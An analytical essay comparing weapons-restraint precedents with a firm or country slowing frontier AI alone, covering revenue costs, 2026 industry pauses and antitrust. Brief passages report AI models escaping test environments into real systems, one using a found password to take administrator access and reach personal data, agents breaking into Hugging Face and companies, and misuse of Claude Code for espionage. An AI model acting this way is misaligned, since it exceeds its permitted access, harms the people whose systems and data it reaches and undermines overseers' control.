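# Where weapons precedents break down for a country or firm that slows frontier AI on its own

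## The weapons precedents and what slowing AI alone would mean

Unilateral restraint means limiting one's own weapon or technology without a binding promise that rivals will do the same. Several states have practised it since the Second World War, with germ weapons, nerve gas, nuclear bombs and nuclear tests. People debating frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) now cite these cases because some of them want a leading country or company to slow down without waiting for its competitors. Slowing down here means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than one could. How well the weapons cases support doing so alone depends on how similar the two situations are and on what exactly the slower party would stop doing.

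### The weapons cases

On 25 November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) confined future research to defence, such as immunisation, and ordered the Pentagon to recommend how to dispose of its stocks. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) found no sign that the United States had sounded out the Soviet Union beforehand. But Nixon endorsed a British draft treaty in the same speech, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention about two and a half years later.

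Britain had already given up both biological and chemical weapons. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told MPs that chemical production ended in 1945 and that the country unilaterally abandoned all offensive chemical and biological weapons in the late 1950s (Hansard, the record of the British parliament, 1992). The Independent dates the Cabinet's decision to halt nerve gas production to 1956.

The United States also halted chemical weapons production in 1969, but Nixon kept the existing stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Hitting a Nerve*. Production resumed in 1987, and by 1990 the Pentagon was preparing to end it for good, as the newspaper reported in *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*.

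Two of the cases concern nuclear bombs. South Africa secretly built six, dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed the programme in 1993. Sweden worked towards a bomb after 1945 but never built one. It wound the work down during the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

A chronology at the Reagan Library lists a unilateral suspension of American nuclear tests on 25 October 1958. The Soviet Union also stopped testing that year and resumed three years later. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests from August 1985 to February 1987, and by Bidgood and Revill's count the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time. In October 1992 the United States wrote a one-year halt into law, partly in response to a new Soviet moratorium, and it has continued the halt ever since.

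### What the cases have in common

In each precedent, a government made a decision about a weapon and could carry it out because it owned the programme. The decision was to stop or perform a definite act, such as filling shells, firing a test device or taking a bomb apart. In most cases, the weapon was of little use to its owner by the time it was given up.

The evidence that a renounced weapon had little military value is fullest for the United States in 1969. The President's Science Advisory Committee had judged biological weapons slow to act, unreliable in the field and quick to spoil in storage. The National Security Council agreed that their value for retaliation was "not great", and the United States had a large nuclear arsenal. The same officials thought chemical weapons a useful deterrent and wanted to keep them. So the United States renounced biological weapons but only stopped adding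 to its chemical stockpile. Only the chemical halt was later reversed. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile* that Congress authorised new production on the ground that the Soviet Union had built up massive stocks while American factories stood idle.

Gorbachev's moratorium fits the pattern less neatly because the Soviet Union still valued its nuclear forces. But the Soviet modernisation programme had slowed while the American one was fully under way, and Ronald Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". Whether or not he was right, American officials thought the Soviets were giving up something they could spare.

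Britain's 1956 decision to stop offensive chemical weapons work also looks less definite in the files than in the summaries. Whitehall guidelines on sensitive papers, which The Independent quoted in a separate article, said that offensive work had "no sharp cut-off" after the decision and mentioned an agreement to make between 200 and 400 tons of nerve agent. Routledge, which publishes an archive-based history of British policy in these years, says ministers reversed the decision in 1963 but never fully carried out the reversal. Even a government that owned the whole programme and wanted to stop took years to do so, and wavered.

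### Slowing AI alone, for a firm and for a country

A firm slows alone when it holds back its own training, research or releases while other firms, at home and abroad, have made no binding promise to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with part of their training in 2026. A country slows alone when its government makes the developers on its territory hold back and other governments have promised nothing. A firm that slows alone can lose customers and staff to a competitor in the same city. A government can restrain that competitor too, but foreign rivals remain free. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI, states the standard objection to a country slowing alone, which is that a government restraining its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme.

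Treaties fall outside both definitions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a pact among states against building AI that far exceeds human abilities, and cites as precedents the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. In both, states promise one another restraint, so they offer little evidence about how a state fares when it holds back without such an agreement.

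"Slowing" also covers at least four different measures, and people often argue about one while their opponents have another in mind.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | Nearest weapons counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Training of any model stronger than existing ones, and the research that prepares it | Use of existing models | Nuclear test moratoria |
| Limit on research and development | Training above a set size, or named lines of research | Smaller training runs, other research, use of existing models | Nixon's order confining biological research to defence |
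| Delay in release | Sale or publication of a finished model | Training, testing and use inside the firm | A state that builds a weapon and does not deploy it |
| Limit on use | Named uses, such as help with weapons | Development and all other uses | Nixon's pledge never to use lethal chemical weapons first |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, combines several of these in one plan. States would prohibit training that uses more than a set amount of compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips). They would also restrict research that weakens the cap, because better training methods would let developers build stronger models without exceeding it. People could keep running existing models, which the paper does not regard as catastrophically dangerous, but any more dangerous models developed later would need monitoring.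 The plan is for collective restraint and relies on states verifying one another's compliance, but a country acting alone could also treat training, research and the use of models separately.

What the slower party gives up depends on how it slows down. A firm that delays a release can still use the finished model in its own research, so its best models may keep improving at nearly the old pace, though the lost revenue may slow the next model indirectly. A limit on use slows development even less. Only a full pause or a limit on research and development directly slows the improvement of a firm's best models, and the fear of falling behind is mostly about those two.

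The nuclear test moratoria are the closest weapons precedent for a full pause on training. The nuclear powers stopped testing, which had helped them improve their arsenals, but kept those arsenals in service, much as a developer that paused training would keep running its current models. One moratorium collapsed after three years, another ended after 19 months without the United States halting its own tests in return, and a third has lasted more than three decades.

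### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Most scholarship comparing AI with weapons history looks at nuclear history, and the most systematic review of that scholarship is Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz ran keyword searches of Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. She screened titles, abstracts and introductions for works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, then followed up their reference lists. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendation about AI, or only wanted existing law to cover particular AI applications, which left 43.

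The works that draw on weapons precedents fall into four groups. One covers the early nuclear years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Another covers security strategy and includes a proposal to deter any state from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack its AI infrastructure. A large group discusses international institutions and agreements, especially whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The rest borrow domestic safety rules from nuclear power, covering risk thresholds, incident reporting and liability for accidents.

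Hatz also lists the differences that critics of the analogy point to. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Experts disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the destructive power of nuclear bombs was clear after Hiroshima. AI also develops quickly, and its path is uncertain.

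She accepts these differences but denies that they make the comparison worthless. In the works she reviews, the analogy is useful in three ways that don't require a close likeness. First, it provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. Second, it provides warnings. On one reading she reports, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have locked in American dominance, and an AI proposal with the same flaw would probably be rejected too. Differences can also serve as warnings, since it is useful to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Third, the analogy makes radical ideas discussable, since serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

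This is persuasive, but it does not cover the claim that matters most here, that a country can safely slow AI alone because others safely gave up weapons alone. Borrowing a concept or a warning from nuclear history requires only a loose resemblance, but this claim is a prediction, and it holds only if whatever made restraint safe then is present now. None of Hatz's four areas is devoted to states that disarmed by themselves. The literature she maps is mainly about treaties, inspectors, deterrence and regulators, so it offers little direct help on this point.

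### Two opposite uses of the precedents

Some argue that states have held back alone before and could do so again. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, an online survey, reviews past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research for lessons about discouraging or prohibiting kinds of AI research. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, revives the Cold War idea of Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), in which one power takes a voluntary step and then keeps trying to persuade the others to match it. McNamara thinks the European Union is the AI power most likely to try this, partly because it trails the United States and China and would gain from a slower race. That motive is plausible, but trailing also means the EU has less frontier development to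 hold back than either leader.

Rivals have matched such steps only some of the time. Bidgood and Revill compare Nixon's renunciation and Gorbachev's moratorium with the cuts to short-range nuclear weapons that George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991, which Gorbachev answered in kind about a week later. They conclude that unilateral steps may be more viable once development or production of the weapon has levelled off, as it had on both sides by 1991. They acknowledge that three cases are few, but if they are right, the lesson is hard to apply to AI, where the best models are still improving fast. In *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, the Association of the United States Army argued in 1986 that the 17-year halt in US chemical weapons production had been counterproductive because the Soviets had gone on manufacturing. The association was arguing for new munitions,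 so it had reason to read the record that way.

The opposing side argues that AI is not a weapon, so the precedents prove nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest as one between industrial bases over inputs such as chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) contrasts AI with landmines and missiles and considers a ban on all its military uses probably infeasible, though it sees room for rules on particular ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that AI lacks the hard line between civilian and military programmes that exists in nuclear technology. The system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A trade commentary, *What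 If Anthropic Is Right*, calls a unilateral pause "surrender" for a company and sees the same logic at work for governments. It presents this as a prediction about markets and cites no case to support it.

AI is not a weapon, but that matters less than those who reject the weapons comparison suppose. NIPP's complaint concerns arms control in which each party counts what the other has, and a country that slows on its own has not agreed to any such count. A difference can also favour restraint, since a developer that pauses training still has a working product, unlike a state that has burned its germ stocks. An essay on superintelligence from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, finds the nuclear parallel partly useful and sets out where it fails. The differences need to be examined one at a time to see which ones matter and whether they favour restraint.

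Eight of them bear on a country or firm that would slow alone:

- What the slower party gives up. Nobody sold germ bombs to hospitals or banks, and a frontier model earns its living from civilian customers.
- Who has to hold back. Governments owned the weapons programmes, while private firms build most frontier models.
- Whether there is a line to stop at. A state has a bomb or lacks one, but the abilities of AI models grow by degrees.
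- What outsiders can see. A nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves fallout that foreign aircraft can sample, and a training run leaves no such trace.
- How fast know-how spreads. States guarded bomb designs closely; AI developers publish many of their methods, and some publish whole models for anyone to download.
- How easily restraint comes undone. South Africa would have had to build its bombs again, whereas a paused AI developer still has its chips, staff and code.
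- Whether the technology endangers its own developer. Nixon gave the "potentially uncontrollable consequences" of germ warfare as a reason for renouncing it, and some AI researchers fear losing control of the systems they build.
- Who controls the key inputs. A handful of suppliers make the most advanced chips, which may give a country that slows some hold over rivals that do not.

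## Giving up a weapon and slowing a civilian technology

A state that renounces a weapon gives up something with no civilian market. Only governments bought germ bombs and nerve gas shells, so when production stopped, the losses fell on the arsenals, their staff and their contractors. Civilian work in the same sciences carried on. Nixon's order ending the US biological weapons programme left immunisation research in place, and Sweden built twelve power reactors after it gave up pursuing a nuclear bomb. The military loss was usually modest too. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, CNAS, 2022) found that most successful bans covered weapons that were not particularly effective.

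Frontier AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most industries can use and adapt, as they did with electricity. Among the weapons cases, nuclear technology comes closest because it also generates power. But nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary. A country that slowed AI would hold back something its own offices, laboratories and software firms already pay for.

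### Revenue, investment and adoption

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, ahead of a stock-market listing, and a company that misstates its accounts in such a filing faces legal liability. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and it reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The company reported about $17 billion for the third quarter.

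OpenAI has not filed accounts, so its figures are weaker evidence. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter, according to one unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, at about $50 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported that this figure had fallen from about $70 billion, partly because of a change in accounting, so the drop does not necessarily mean that OpenAI lost customers.

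The adoption figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies themselves. Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026). OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026).

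Investment far exceeds sales. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) totals the contracts for computing power and other infrastructure in Anthropic's filing at up to $807 billion, including some the company can cancel.

The two companies' third-quarter revenue comes to about $27 billion, roughly 0.1% of world output over those three months, although the sum is imprecise because they calculate revenue differently. The larger numbers are forecasts, such as the estimate by the market research firm IDC, which Anthropic quoted to investors, that AI investment could have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. A company selling shares has an incentive to pick a high estimate. Most of what a country would risk by slowing AI is therefore income it expects but does not yet have.

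### Separating civilian from military uses

A country could avoid much of this loss if it could stop the dangerous uses of AI and keep the rest. Nuclear technology allows this to a fair degree. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3–5%, while *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) puts bomb material above 90%. Because the gap is wide and enrichment can be measured, a state can fuel its power stations without holding material it could put in a bomb.

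Civilian and military nuclear technology were never completely separate. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons. In 1953 Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under the name Atoms for Peace. Some of that technology and some of the trained people ended up in weapons programmes, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

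AI models have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level. In a passage that Dodge and Hochberg say Claude largely wrote, they describe one model drafting a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. The group did not need a military version of the model, and an inspector would have had no suspicious material to find.

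A government that wants the next model to be no better at breaking into computers probably has to hold back a model that would also be better at fixing them. Slowing AI therefore means giving up more than renouncing a weapon does. The overlap does simplify the rule in one respect. A cap on the size of training runs applies to civilian work too, so a developer gains nothing by calling its work civilian.

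### Testing the claim that AI is the worst case on every count

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes the pessimistic view furthest. He compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is the hardest case on all of them. His ratings for nuclear weapons and AI follow.

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
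| Dual use | Separable by enrichment | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Reputational cost of building it | High | Low |
| Entry barriers | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to act | Decades | Years |
| Economic and military motives | Military only | Both |

Dasdan's ratings for strategic value, dual use and motives all rest on the fact that the same AI serves the economy and the armed forces. He is right about this, and it does make restraint harder, but he counts it three times when it should count once.

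Dasdan's rating for entry barriers is wrong at the frontier. He puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for a bomb, but Anthropic's computing contracts alone run to hundreds of billions. Following the leaders is much cheaper. The Chinese firm DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million, although Dodge and Hochberg think it almost certainly used the outputs of Western models to do so. Cheap copying is a problem for a country that slows down, but it does not put dozens of new developers at the frontier.

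Older or cheaper models can replace the newest one for much work, contrary to Dasdan's further claim that AI has no substitutes. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that freely downloadable models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform, which suggests that customers pay for the best model where quality matters most to them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the free models trail proprietary ones by about four months. Such a short lag is hard to reconcile with Dasdan's claim that anyone who holds back falls irreversibly behind.

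His own dates don't support his argument about time. He allows nuclear arms control 26 years, from 1942 to 1968. For AI he starts in 2012 and says that experts surveyed in 2018 gave even odds of human-level AI within roughly two decades, which is also about 26 years after his starting date. The survey he cites, by Katja Grace and colleagues, put even odds of AI outperforming humans at every task about 45 years away, which would leave even more time. Progress since 2018 may well have shortened either span. But the comparison is about negotiating treaties, and a government acting alone needs much less time, as Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons in a single announcement.

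Dasdan's table gives nuclear weapons a stigma, while his text describes a mixture of stigma and prestige. AI's reputation is also mixed. It brings its developers prestige, but Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A country can restrain its own developers without verification, which matters mainly for knowing what rivals are doing.

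Dasdan calls the paper preliminary and invites criticism. It models whether many parties can agree to hold back, and each party in the model can only restrain or accelerate. A country slowing alone can also choose how much to slow and which activities to stop.

### Rules for harmful uses or limits on development

If the same technology does both good and harm, governments could ban the harmful uses without restricting its development. The AI Frontiers commentary recommends this, preferring international standards and existing regulators in each sector to an agency modelled on nuclear inspection. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing AI to industrialisation. Factories made aerial bombing and poison gas possible, and governments banned or regulated those weapons without taking control of industry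 as a whole. He would likewise ban destructive uses of AI that would also be unacceptable from a human, such as cyberattacks, and would add laws against government surveillance.

Patel's other reason is that he distrusts the state. He was writing after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He expects governments to bend terms such as "autonomy risk" to their own purposes, so he worries more about a regulator with power over AI development than about the gaps it would fill.

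The case for use rules is strong when harm begins with a person misusing a finished product, but some harm begins before the product is finished. Four of Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic blamed an error that had left the tests connected to the internet. One early model was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password, took administrator access to an outside system and reached an individual's personal data, though nobody had sold the model or asked it to attack that system.

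Theft is another risk that arises before a model has any customers. Anthropic delayed training its next base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. A third risk comes from using AI to build AI. Anthropic warned investors that models could pass flaws on to their successors in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz, a commentator who counts himself among those worried about AI, says in *AI #132 Part 2* that his side has warned against rules aimed at how AI is used.

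Patel could answer that breaking into computers is already illegal, that courts can hold a careless developer liable, and that a properly isolated test would have prevented the incident. That is a good answer to the break-ins, but a weaker one to flaws inherited from one model to the next, where there may be no unlawful act until much later. In his own essay, Patel lists slowing AI-driven AI research to a pace that people can monitor among the steps that would make development safer. He concedes that firms that take such steps fall behind competitors, and that this is a collective action problem. A ban on harmful uses would not solve that problem.

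Both the AI Frontiers commentary and Afina and Lewis favor the US Food and Drug Administration as an institutional model. The agency makes companies test a new drug and win approval before selling it. This model is stricter than it sounds, because applying it to AI would delay releases.

### What a six-month delay would cost

A pause in training can leave existing models in use, which critics overlook when they compare slowing AI with closing down an industry. Software firms would keep their coding assistants, and hospitals would keep their transcription tools. The country would miss the benefits of better models for as long as the pause delayed them.

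Anthropic's third-quarter sales of $17 billion come to $68 billion a year. For a rough calculation, suppose that better models would steadily raise that annual rate by $40 billion each year. Anthropic's sales have been growing faster than that, but some of the growth comes from new customers and added computing capacity. With no delay, the annual rate would climb from $68 billion to $108 billion over the first year, and the company would take in $88 billion that year.

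If training stops for six months and then resumes at its old pace, sales stay flat for half a year and then start to climb. The company takes in $73 billion in the first year, $15 billion less than it would have without the pause. After that, sales run six months behind their old path, which costs the company $20 billion a year (half of the $40 billion yearly gain) until it catches up. It loses none of the original $68 billion.

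That result assumes that every customer stays. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If those customers insisted on the newest model and could buy it elsewhere, a pause would threaten most of the company's existing sales as well. The table shows the first-year loss if the company kept each of three shares of its existing sales. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the lost customers leave on the first day.

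| Existing sales kept | Existing sales lost | Lost through delay | Total loss | Share of the expected $88bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $15bn | $15bn | 17% |
| 80% | $13.6bn | $15bn | $28.6bn | 33% |
| 20% | $54.4bn | $15bn | $69.4bn | 79% |

The bottom row is close to a worst case. People move to the newest Claude partly because switching is easy, and many would have stayed with the older one if Anthropic had released nothing new. The share of users who stay during a pause depends mostly on whether rivals sell something better, so a firm pausing alone would probably be lower in the table than one whose whole national industry paused with it.

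### Costs outside the example

Investors pay for expected growth, so they can lose much more than a year's missing sales. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August 2026 to roughly $1.5 trillion by the time of its filing, while its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Slower growth explains only part of the $500 billion drop, because falling prices and competition also lowered the valuation. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company told investors that it would not slow the frontier on its own and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. A firm that has raised money on those terms will find it harder to pause, even if it has enough cash to do so.

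A fall in a firm's share price does not in itself reduce a country's output, but the losses can spread to other firms. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, and the International Monetary Fund has warned that falling share prices, bad debts and revenue shortfalls could occur together.

The bills also continue during a pause. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, and it owes that money regardless of its sales. Yeni Şafak puts this at nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 pace. At the third-quarter pace it is about six years, so the company's ability to pay depends heavily on continued growth. A pause would free some of the hardware to serve existing customers. Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments in June and lost $567 million on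 its operations in the third quarter, so it could survive a six-month pause if most of its customers stayed.

Customers might not stay. Five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers can cut their spending at any time. A model on sale also loses value as it ages. The price of AI text processing has dropped from $17 to 50 cents since the end of 2024, according to the investment research firm Morningstar. If free models are about four months behind, they could match a firm's paid product during a six-month pause.

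Some opponents of slowing care most about the medicine and science that better models might bring, which revenue doesn't measure. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic, in its filing, promised leaps in curing diseases. If a new model led to a treatment that saved 10,000 lives a year, getting that treatment six months late would mean 5,000 more deaths, a serious loss that later sales could not make up for. The size of the loss depends on how often a treatment is held up by the lack of a better AI model, because clinical trials and approval take years and would take as long under a pause. Existing models would also keep helping researchers during the pause.

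The example also leaves out savings. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. A pause that prevented such an accident would save some of the revenue that the table lists as lost.

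## Governments that own weapons and firms that own AI models

In the United States, the companies that would bear the cost of a pause in AI training also decide whether to pause. In each of the weapons cases, the government decided whether to stop. Nixon could end the American germ weapons programme in a single announcement because the government owned the laboratories and the stocks. F. W. de Klerk, South Africa's president, ended his country's nuclear programme by giving orders to state bodies. Where private contractors made parts of a weapon, production ended when the state stopped buying them.

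A frontier AI company has many customers who can switch to a rival, and its researchers can take jobs elsewhere. Its chief executive answers to a board and to investors. The chief executive can order a pause as quickly as a president could end a weapons programme, but competitors may overtake the company during the pause. A government that wants the company to slow down needs a legal power to compel it, and has to use that power on every rival in its territory too.

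A government puts little pressure on an AI firm by ceasing to buy from it. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, Trump also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The dispute was about military use, not the pace of AI, but it shows how little leverage the government has as a customer. Anthropic's sales kept growing, whereas a nerve gas contractor that lost the government's business would have closed its plant.

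### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it removed that promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and assigned the engineers to secure its systems.

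On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time making models safer. Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. The access lets outsiders check what the company does but does not in itself slow training.

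Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators the same access soon afterwards. He also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety, according to the Brazilian report *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, wrote only that Amodei was right.

Later that month OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns; the date is from a chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* reports that OpenAI announced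 still more powerful models in the following months.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model acquires its general abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

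Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller research runs continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the lost time.

Within hours, OpenAI replied with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and for developers to prove that their safeguards work before they build anything stronger. The first test would be whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI would track progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures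 hard to compare. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants Congress to decide both questions.

### How much the firms gave up

The pauses were short relative to how fast the work was moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that speed held, then even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

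The cost to Anthropic is also modest if its customers stay. Under the assumptions of the earlier six-month example, a six-week delay would cost about $4.3 billion in the first year, or 5% of expected revenue.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, eleven days after the company listed on the stock market. One day's trading in a new stock is weak evidence, and the price may have risen for other reasons. Anthropic also had new products to sell in the meantime. It had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. A six-month pause with nothing new to sell would be a harder test of investors' confidence.

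A firm that pauses cannot assume that a rival with similar problems will pause too. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so even though it had disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May. 9to5Google and Business Today reported that Google restricted access to the new model at first.

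### Competition between firms

Amodei described six weeks as substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The lead over the nearest American rival is smaller, so with a longer pause Anthropic could lose its position among American developers well before a Chinese company caught up.

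OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its September pause, saying that stopping had hurt its competitive position and that this was a reason for shared standards. Altman also complained that developers know too little about one another's practices. A company that lacks this knowledge may pause when its rivals are already being careful, or carry on because it wrongly assumes that they are not.

Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and bases much of his strategy on it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The weapons cases have no close equivalent, since Soviet weapons scientists could not press their government for better safety rules by choosing to work for the Pentagon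 instead. Safety researchers who resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 put pressure on both companies by accusing the industry of rushing towards superintelligence without adequate controls.

However, this mechanism works best for practices that barely slow a company down. A company can host an outside evaluator without delaying a training run, but stopping training for six months gives ambitious researchers a reason to leave, and they may matter as much to the company as the cautious ones who joined because of the pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic pulls others into a race for capability as well as a race for safety, which is a bad trade if the safety standards at the top are still inadequate. Amodei admits that leading the field accelerates it, but answers that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead at several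 points. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has sometimes done this, but not always.

### Antitrust law

Companies that fear slowing alone could agree to slow together, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts almost automatically treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal. A promise among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to train no model above a certain size for six months could look very much like such an agreement.

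A good motive is a weak defence under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A friendly administration does not provide much protection either. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Court held that tacit approval from government officials gave the oil companies no immunity.

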